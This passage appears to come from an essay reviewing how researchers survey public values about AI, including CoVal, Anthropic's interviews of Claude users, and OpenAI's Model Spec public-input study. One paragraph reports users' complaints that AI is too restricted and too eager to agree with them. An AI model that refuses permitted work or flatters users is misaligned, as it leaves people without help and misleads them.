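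Participants also saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and picked the ones they thought wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may instead be so general that they apply equally well to advice about an abortion and advice about homework. The software also chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own value, which could have made the two percentages more alike.

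The agreement in the graph partly reflects the interview's design. When someone began with "Abortion is murder", the interviewer treated this as an ideological statement and looked for a more personal value behind it. Others may find that value easier to accept, but the person may also sincerely believe that abortion is morally wrong. People whose first answers seemed ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else, which is evidence against the idea that the interviewer talked them out of their views. Still, a card can describe something a person cares about and leave out what they care about most.

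The stories are a bigger weakness. The researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this with an equally persuasive story in which the person moves from the "wiser" value back to the other one. If most readers approved of that change too, the arrow would only show that GPT-4 writes persuasively.

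Klingefjord and colleagues also note that they tested the method only on Americans, and that the best value for a human adviser may not be the best for a chatbot. They expect some conflicts to be pure struggles for power, with no wiser value that both sides could accept. Such conflicts would appear as circles of arrows in the graph, and the method cannot resolve them. The graph contained only one small circle, but three questions are too few to show how often such conflicts occur.

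### Criteria that people write themselves

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset OpenAI released in January 2026, records what people think a good answer to a particular question should do or avoid, which is narrower than what values cards record. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, who took part in OpenAI's 2025 study of public input, saw up to 20 invented questions to a chatbot. For each question, they ranked four possible answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

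The criteria for answering whether a universal basic income would help the American economy included citing real trials and giving both sides. One participant objected to any hint that poorer people are lazy. Such criteria are much more useful to a developer than a high rating for "fairness". The scale also lets people oppose a trait, rather than just call it unimportant.

However, participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. A written-in criterion shows that one person wanted something, but not whether anyone else agreed. After cleaning, the dataset had an average of 15.4 criteria per question. If everyone who saw a question rated the same six ready-made criteria, more than half of the criteria for a typical question have only one rating.

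This matters when Hitzig and colleagues turn the criteria into a score for a chatbot's answer. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

average rating × ⁴√(number of raters)

before they rescale the total. Someone who writes a criterion and gives it a 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. One enthusiastic author can therefore count as much as 16 people with moderate views, and people probably give high ratings to criteria they took the trouble to write. A second round, in which other participants rated a random selection of the written-in criteria, would fix most of this.

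Hitzig and colleagues also released a shorter version, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per question. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Language models helped clean the data and merge similar criteria, so the models influenced what remained.

The criteria help predict which answers people prefer. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. Results were similar for people who had never seen the criteria. If participants had merely invented their criteria to justify a choice they had already made, the criteria should have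 been worse at predicting other people's choices between new answers.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited Claude users to be interviewed by Claude. It expected the interview to take 10 to 15 minutes and invited only people who had signed up at least two weeks earlier (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

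In the interview, Claude asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to each person's answers. According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, Claude first asked what people had last used AI for. It then asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step in that direction. Later, it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

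Claude also classified the answers. It assigned each person one main hope but as many concerns as they had raised, with an average of 2.3. These were the five most common of each:

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better or more meaningful work | 19% | Unreliable AI | 27% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 14% | Jobs and the economy | 22% |
| Help with managing daily life | 14% | Loss of human autonomy | 22% |
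| More free time | 11% | Loss of thinking skills | 16% |
| Financial independence | 10% | Gaps in laws and oversight | 15% |

The hopes are mostly personal goals, while the concerns are closer to the values in other surveys. The top concern fits earlier evidence that members of the public want AI to work correctly. About 13% mentioned surveillance or privacy, while 2% asked for privacy when Kirk and colleagues had people describe an ideal chatbot. The samples differ, but the gap supports the idea that people think of privacy more readily when they consider what could go wrong than when they describe a chatbot's character.

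People also raised concerns that a list based on ethics guidelines would probably have missed. Nearly 12% complained that AI is too restricted, and 11% that it is too eager to agree with its users. Only 5% mentioned bias or discrimination, but in the Pew survey, which asked about bias directly, 55% of Americans were highly concerned about it.

Many people first described their hopes in terms of productivity, but gave a different answer when Claude asked what it would make possible for them. A worker in Colombia valued efficiency because "it allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". In a survey with a single text box, this person might have counted as someone who wants to get more work done. But asking what productivity is for also invites people to name something nobler, so the follow-up may have uncovered a motive they already had or prompted them to construct one.

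The interviews also showed hopes and fears in the same person. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The questions encouraged such pairs, because Claude asked about people's hopes and then about anything that would run against them. Anthropic acknowledges this but points out that the link was much weaker for some topics than for others, so the order of the questions can't fully explain the link.

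### What the interviews lost

The participants were volunteers from one company's active users. People who had tried Claude and stopped using it, or had never used AI, could not take part. The interviews were also spread very unevenly across the 159 countries, with nearly half from North America and Western Europe and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa.

Claude users also appear to be unusually positive about AI. Anthropic rated the overall attitude to AI in each transcript and found that 67% of participants were positive, with no country below 60%. In the probability surveys that Roser compared, more Americans were negative than positive. The questions weren't the same, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

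Using an AI interviewer may also have affected who took part and what they said. Someone who is angry with AI companies might not want to confide in a product made by one, and those who do take part may soften their criticism. In a test of the same tool on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic warned that knowing an AI was interviewing them about AI could change people's answers. The test also showed the limits of self-reports: participants described AI as mainly a collaborator in 65% of cases, but only 47% of tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude use fitted that description. The two datasets covered different people, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from flattering self-descriptions.

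Using Claude both to interview people and to classify their answers adds another risk, because its errors in the two roles could reinforce each other. If Claude tends to interpret a remark about long hours as a wish for free time, it may ask a follow-up question along those lines and later classify the reply the same way. To check for this, two human coders and another company's model could independently classify a random sample of a thousand transcripts. The human coders wouldn't settle every case, since two people using the same codebook agreed only moderately on the answers in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study.

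### Closed questions to the American public

Anthropic's other large study included people who don't use AI, but it had no interviews. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov ran it in November and December 2025 with members of its panel. YouGov set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and weighted the results to match the population. People chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and marked which of 20 possible harms worried them.

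The most popular hope in the survey was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% put in their top three. In the interviews, only 9% had a main hope that involved solving society's problems, including disease. This difference is partly because survey respondents had three choices, while each interviewee had only one main hope. The magic-wand question was also about what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal wish. A person can want more time with their children and still think that curing cancer is the best thing AI could do.

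Three of the concerns are similar enough to compare:

| Concern | Raised in interviews | Marked in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 22% | 64% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 14% | 52% |

The survey figures are about three to four times as high, but the order is the same. This resembles Schwartz's finding that a group's order of priorities changes less between methods than other results do. Comparing the two columns does not show that the public worries three times as much as Claude users.

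In the survey, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. In the interviews, about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy, so regular use of AI seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the survey's list, which reminded people of a harm they might not have thought of. Volunteers for a Claude interview may also be more optimistic than other regular users.

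The survey gives a better estimate than the interviews of how many Americans share a concern, even though YouGov's panel isn't a probability sample and leaves out people without internet access. But it can't establish, as an interview can, whether a respondent who marks "job loss" fears for their own job, their children's prospects or the whole economy. The survey also found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so people who volunteer for an AI company's interview may not be typical.

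### How AI interviewers compare with people and text boxes

Two experiments help separate the quality of AI interviews from who volunteers for them. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) recruited 466 people to match the American population on age, income, politics, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to either an AI interview about what makes life meaningful or text boxes on the same subject. People in the interviews wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 in the text boxes.

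Two sociology students compared 20 pairs of responses, each pairing an interview with a text-box answer that ranked similarly in length. They found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgments and the text-box answer more informative in one. Participants saw less of a difference, rating how well their answers captured their views at 3.58 out of 4 for the interviews and 3.45 for the text boxes.

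The interview also probably made some people clearer about what gave their life meaning. Afterwards, 52% said they could clearly identify it, compared with 41% of those who had used text boxes, and people were randomly assigned to the two formats. This effect would be a success for a public value forum, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what people thought before anyone asked, because the interview helps to form the answers it records.

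Answers that people form in this way can still be informative. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an earlier study that used AI interviews to ask people why they didn't invest in the stock market. Their answers predicted their choices in a survey eight months later.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AI with human interviewers. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a small AI model or a trained but non-expert person. The chats were about asking for help with their studies. The interviews lasted about equally long, but the AI asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers 14, mainly because the AI took three seconds to come up with a question and the humans took 39. Students wrote 65% more in total for the AI, though their individual answers tended to be shorter.

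Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the human interviewers, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But with so few students, the true human advantage could be about 0.7 points, which would be substantial. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of those interviewed by humans did. Perhaps it feels less rude to ignore a machine, or the AI kept probing after they had run out of things to say. The AI also malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded the four interviews affected. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

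Human interviewers may also be at a disadvantage in a text chat, because they can't use their voice or build trust in person. Geiecke and Jaravel had sociology students grade interviews against what a top expert could have achieved face to face. People interviewing face to face scored 3.6 out of 5, an AI using voice 3.4, an AI using text 2.8 and people using text 2.3. Each average is based on only 15 to 17 grades, so the gap between the top two is weak evidence of a real difference.

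High satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence than these comparisons. In Anthropic's test with professionals, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at least 5 out of 7. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a report on a similar tool, cautions that such ratings show whether people found an interview clear and comfortable, not whether their answers were deep, complete or accurate.

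With AI interviewers, researchers can now ask thousands of people follow-up questions in short text interviews. Neither experiment was about AI values, though, and people may talk differently to an AI when AI is the subject.

### Comparing the methods in one sample

Researchers could test this by drawing a probability sample of the public and randomly assigning each person to a closed survey, a human interviewer or an AI interviewer. All three would cover the same topics, such as what people want from a bank's lending system and from a chatbot. Half of the AI interviews could carry an AI company's name and half a university's, to test whether people hold back when they think a company is conducting the interview.

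Human coders would read only the respondents' words, without the interviewer's questions, so that they couldn't easily tell whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview. With 1,000 AI interviews and 400 human ones, the margin of error for a difference between the two would be about six percentage points. If both kinds of interview brought out the same values and meanings in similar proportions, researchers could rely on AI for this kind of work. If people told human interviewers about concerns they kept from the AI, the money saved by using AI wouldn't justify missing those concerns.

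A month later, everyone would answer the same set of trade-off questions. Because people had been assigned to interviews at random, any clear difference between the groups would mean the interviews had changed people's priorities. The researchers could also check which method's initial answers best predicted the later ones. If a few ticked boxes predicted the later answers as well as a 15-minute conversation did, the conversation would still be useful for learning what people mean, but not for finding out what they would choose.

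## How much weight survey results should carry in decisions about AI

Tahaei and colleagues note that American government documents on AI often cite survey results, and that public surveys also influence the plans of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. But even if researchers knew exactly what everyone would choose, developers would still have to decide what to do with that knowledge, and people could disagree about whether anyone has to act on it.

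### Four roles for a survey result

Suppose 70% of the public want a bank's lending software to put privacy ahead of performance. The bank's developers believe that collecting more data about applicants would prevent some wrongful refusals. Their next step depends on the role they give the survey:

| Role | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Binding instruction | Collect less data, whatever they think of the result |
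| One input among several | Weigh the 70% against the law, the cost of errors and expert advice, then decide |
| Prompt to justify departures | Decide for themselves, but explain publicly if they collect more data |
| No role | Decide without looking at the result |

The argument for making survey results binding is that developers have no more right than anyone else to decide how much privacy to give up for more accurate decisions, and the public can't vote them out if they decide badly. But binding surveys would give great power to whoever writes the questions, because the wording can change which value respondents rank first.

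Sometimes a survey should have no role. If most people wanted a bank to charge a religious minority more for loans, the bank should still refuse. A public survey is also the wrong way to find out how many applicants the bank's lending software wrongly turns down.

Most of the dispute is over which of the two middle roles a survey should have. If it is one input among several, developers can overrule the public without telling anyone. Requiring them to justify departures from the results still lets them overrule the public, but other people can examine their reasons.

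### From what people want to what developers should do

Jakesch and colleagues warn that their 2022 survey can't show that safety ought to come before autonomy, even though most respondents put it first. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought" and usually trace it to David Hume. The survey result describes people's opinions, so a developer who concludes from it that safety should come first needs a further premise about why those opinions should count.

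One possible reason to give survey results weight is democratic legitimacy. On this view, when a decision affects everyone and people disagree, the majority should decide, even if it may be wrong, because voting is a fair way to settle the matter. But a survey lacks much of what makes an election fair. In an election, every adult citizen can take part, people know their votes will decide something, and both sides can campaign beforehand. It is also unclear which majority should decide about a product used worldwide, since priorities can differ sharply between countries, as they did in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

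Another possible premise is that people are better off when AI systems follow their priorities. Most people know their own lives better than a developer does, but they may misjudge the consequences of a choice, for example by choosing privacy without realizing that it makes a missed diagnosis more likely. Strength of feeling also matters. If one design would make 60 people slightly better off and 40 much worse off, following the majority would reduce welfare overall.

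A developer could also appeal to consent, arguing that it is wrong to impose a system on people on terms they haven't accepted. This argument gives surveys the least support. The people who put safety among their top five values in 2022 couldn't consent on behalf of those who didn't, and they had accepted a short description of safety rather than any particular system. Consent is a better argument for letting people choose their own settings. That works for a chatbot's tone but not for lending, where an applicant can't choose how the bank treats other applicants.

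The three premises require different evidence. A developer who appeals to legitimacy needs a sample in which everyone had a fair chance of selection. A developer who appeals to welfare needs to know how strongly people feel and how the system affects them. A developer who appeals to consent needs the agreement of each person affected.

### Asking developers to explain themselves

Jakesch and colleagues propose a use for the survey that doesn't require the majority to be right. They present their approach as a source of "values levers", Katie Shilton's term, from her research on technology design, for processes within an organization that bring hidden value judgments into the open so that people can debate and record them. Guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held priority, instead of telling them which values to put first.

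For example, respondents in the 2022 survey tended to put privacy ahead of performance in all four settings. If a clinic's developers wanted to collect more patient records anyway, they would have to write down that they were going against this priority, estimate how many extra cases the data would help to detect, and explain why less data wouldn't be enough. A colleague or regulator could then challenge the estimate. The developers could reasonably point out that the preference for privacy was weakest in the clinic setting. Without the survey, they might have treated collecting the extra records as a purely technical matter.

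This approach still needs the modest moral premise that people who make decisions for others owe them an explanation. It also lets developers follow the majority without explaining anything, even if the majority is badly informed. And when the public splits almost evenly, as it did between performance and fairness, neither choice goes against a widely held priority. The most disputed decision could therefore escape scrutiny, unless the guidelines also required an explanation for close calls.

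Someone outside the company also has to judge the explanations, because a company that approves its own can depart from public priorities as often as it likes.

### When majorities contradict one another

Even developers who want to follow the majority may find that there is no consistent majority to follow. Suppose three equally large groups rank safety, privacy and fairness as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
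|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Safety | Privacy | Fairness |
| Group 2 | Privacy | Fairness | Safety |
| Group 3 | Fairness | Safety | Privacy |

Safety beats privacy by two to one, because only the people in group 2 prefer privacy. Privacy beats fairness by two to one, with only group 3 against. But fairness also beats safety by two to one, with only group 1 against. Whichever value the developers put first, two-thirds of people would prefer a particular other value. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent.

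If developers try to break the circle by comparing two values and then comparing the winner with the third, whoever chooses the order decides the result. Fairness wins if they start with safety and privacy, safety wins if they start with privacy and fairness, and privacy wins if they start with fairness and safety.

Ratings can break the tie, but a small change in one group's ratings may decide the result. If everyone gives their first choice a 5, their second a 3 and their third a 1, all three values average 3. If the people in group 3 raise safety from 3 to 4, its average becomes 3.33 and it wins, although nobody's ranking has changed.

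Such circles can't occur when opinion is lopsided enough. If more than half of people put the same value first, it beats every other value. Three majorities also can't form a circle if each is larger than two-thirds, because anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of them.

In the 2022 survey, people compared privacy, performance and fairness in all three pairs. They preferred privacy to both of the others, so the overall preferences among these three values weren't circular, regardless of which value won the near-tie between performance and fairness. Safety was compared only with autonomy and transparency, so the trade-off questions can't show whether people would have chosen it over privacy or fairness.

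### When the majority isn't the group at risk

A clear majority can still outvote the people most affected by a decision. Imagine a face recognition system for airport gates that works well for 90% of travellers but often fails for the other 10%. Researchers ask whether developers should make the system faster for the average traveller or equally accurate for everyone:

| | Share of travellers | Chose speed | Chose equal accuracy |
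|---|---|---|---|
| System works well | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| System often fails | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 45% |

Speed wins, even though nearly all the travellers whom the system fails want equal accuracy. Equal accuracy would win only if each of these travellers counted more than 2.25 times as much as anyone else. Someone who cares about welfare might accept that weighting, because most travellers would lose a few seconds while those the system fails face repeated delays and suspicion, but someone who believes in one person, one vote would not. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much each person's answer should count.

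Developers could avoid choosing a weight by setting a minimum accuracy for every group and consulting the majority only about improvements beyond it. They would still have to choose the minimum, preferably with the people at risk. Guessing what those people want is unreliable, as the 2022 answers from people who reported discrimination showed.

### Experts and everyone else

There is a strong case for giving experts' answers more weight on technical questions. How much accuracy a medical system would lose with less data is a factual question, and a specialist who has tested the system will usually know more about it than a patient. Averaging their answers would probably give a worse estimate than using the specialist's alone.

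Whether the loss is acceptable is a different kind of question. Jakesch and colleagues argue that people without technical training have legitimate ethical knowledge, some of which experts may lack. For example, a person who has tried to appeal a refused loan may know how little an explanation helps when nobody answers the phone. Training in philosophy can help someone spot a contradiction in an argument, which is a reason to listen to philosophers but not to give them extra votes.

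Survey questions often mix matters of fact with value judgments. The 2022 question about privacy and performance, for instance, left out how much accuracy would be lost by protecting privacy. Two people who valued privacy equally could have given opposite answers because one imagined one extra error in 1,000 decisions and the other imagined a hundred. Experts could prevent this by supplying the figures and leaving the judgment to the public, as in the German energy forums. Because experts might disagree about the figures or have a financial interest in them, a survey could give respondents a range of estimates and identify who made each one.

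Technical knowledge may also matter less than people expect. Respondents who said they were familiar with machine learning didn't have clearly different priorities in any of the 2022 survey's seven ratings or five trade-offs. But they judged their own familiarity, and the questions gave them no figures to apply their knowledge to.

### Arnstein's ladder

Some critics think the argument about weighting answers misses a larger problem, that respondents have no power over what happens to their answers. They often cite Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 arranged forms of citizen participation in US city planning on a ladder with eight rungs. From bottom to top, the rungs are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. On the lowest rungs officials only appear to involve people, while at the top citizens run the programme.

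Attitude surveys belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation. Tahaei and colleagues use the ladder to argue that consulting people is legitimate but not enough alone. In a survey, information flows only from respondents to researchers, who decide what to ask and how to use the answers. Arnstein favoured committees and partnerships in which citizens take part in the decisions. Tahaei and colleagues also want the people a survey concerns to help design it. They warn of "participation washing", in which a company consults people mainly to make its plans look respectable.

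Supporters of surveys can reply that deeper participation reaches few people. Even a randomly chosen committee of 50 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A survey of 2,000 would include about 40 people from that group. Putting those 2,000 people into discussion groups of 25 would take 80 meetings, and people with jobs, children or poor health would find it hardest to attend.

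But the ladder ranks forms of participation by how much power people have, not by how many take part. If a company promised in advance to follow a survey's result, respondents would have more power than members of a committee whose advice it could ignore. A company could also use both methods. A committee of affected people could write the questions, use the survey to check whether the wider public shared its concerns, and demand a response from the company.

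### OpenAI's public-input study

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, including what they should refuse to do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared these rules with the views of the more than 1,000 people whose answers make up the CoVal dataset. About a third of them lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language.

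The participants ranked four possible answers to each question and explained their rankings, but didn't read the Model Spec. Hitzig and colleagues report that the questions covered parts of the Model Spec on which people's values might reasonably differ, including fairness, uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation.

OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers by how well they fit the Model Spec, and called this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

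If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed with participants 50% of the time. Some of the agreement may also have come from the model that ranked the answers rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. The researchers could check this by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec. If it still agreed with participants nearly 80% of the time, the original figure would be weak evidence about the Model Spec.

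OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to participants' views. In one approach, a language model suggested changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach had missed.

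OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, lists one of the changes that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is acceptable whatever its topic, including a particular politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
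| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and product work on safeguards |

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 12, 2025 update included several improvements based on the study. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October contained the new wording on political content. It still ruled out tailored political persuasion, as well as erotica outside contexts such as art or science.

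OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says any employee can propose a change, but people from a range of departments approve the final text. In the 2025 study, internal reviewers considered participants' preferences alongside planned product changes, safety policy and risks participants hadn't judged. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

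Public opinion was therefore one input among several in the study, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The study also partly resembled a values lever, because OpenAI publicly explained why it hadn't adopted two popular proposals.

The case for rejecting tailored political content is fairly strong because the main risk is to people outside the conversation. The October Model Spec gives the example of a 41-year-old father who asks a chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot can offer general arguments for the other side but shouldn't tailor them to him. If it did, anyone could pretend to be such a person and get material for manipulating people like him. Participants who ranked answers to one question at a time had little reason to think of this risk.

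The reason for deferring erotica is harder to assess. OpenAI had already said it was exploring ways to allow it for adults, so the disagreement was about whether the safeguards were ready. Outsiders can't judge that unless the company says what would count as ready.

OpenAI was also less willing to change rules with more authority. Users can adjust many of a chatbot's defaults, such as its tone, but they can't override the rules on tailored political persuasion or erotica. Public input therefore had the least influence where users couldn't make their own choice. OpenAI can reply that it keeps such rules fixed because mistakes could seriously harm people. The risk of serious harm is a reason for caution, but it also makes it more important that outsiders can question the rules.

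### What would narrow the disagreement

No experiment can show whether the majority should decide or how much extra weight the people most at risk should have, but several of the arguments depend on facts that researchers could check.

OpenAI could resurvey its participants after explaining the risk of political targeting to a random half of them. If support for tailored political content fell below 50% in that half but not in the other, the company's decision would match what people want once they know about the risk. If support stayed high, OpenAI would have to argue that preventing harm to others matters more than the majority's wishes.

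The welfare premise can also be tested. A company could randomly assign willing users to a version of a chatbot that follows the public's priorities or one that follows the developers', then compare complaints, serious errors and the users' own judgments after a few months. If people did no better with the version based on public priorities, welfare would be a poor reason to follow surveys. Researchers would have to report results separately for the people most at risk, since an average could hide harm to them.

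To study legitimacy, researchers could describe the same decision to everyone but randomly vary who made it: a company alone, a company that explained why it had overruled a survey, a citizens' committee or a majority vote. The most informative answers would come from people who disliked the decision. If they accepted it nearly as readily from a company that explained itself as from a vote, there would be less need to make surveys binding. But people can accept an unfair procedure, so this wouldn't prove that the company had a right to decide.

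Before seeing a survey's results, companies could also commit to how they will use them. For example, a company might promise to follow any priority supported by two-thirds of the public and a majority of the people most at risk, or else to publish its reasons for not following it within 60 days, for an outside body to review. After a few years, anyone could count how often the company had changed a rule it would otherwise have kept. If it never had, critics would have good evidence that the surveys were only for show.
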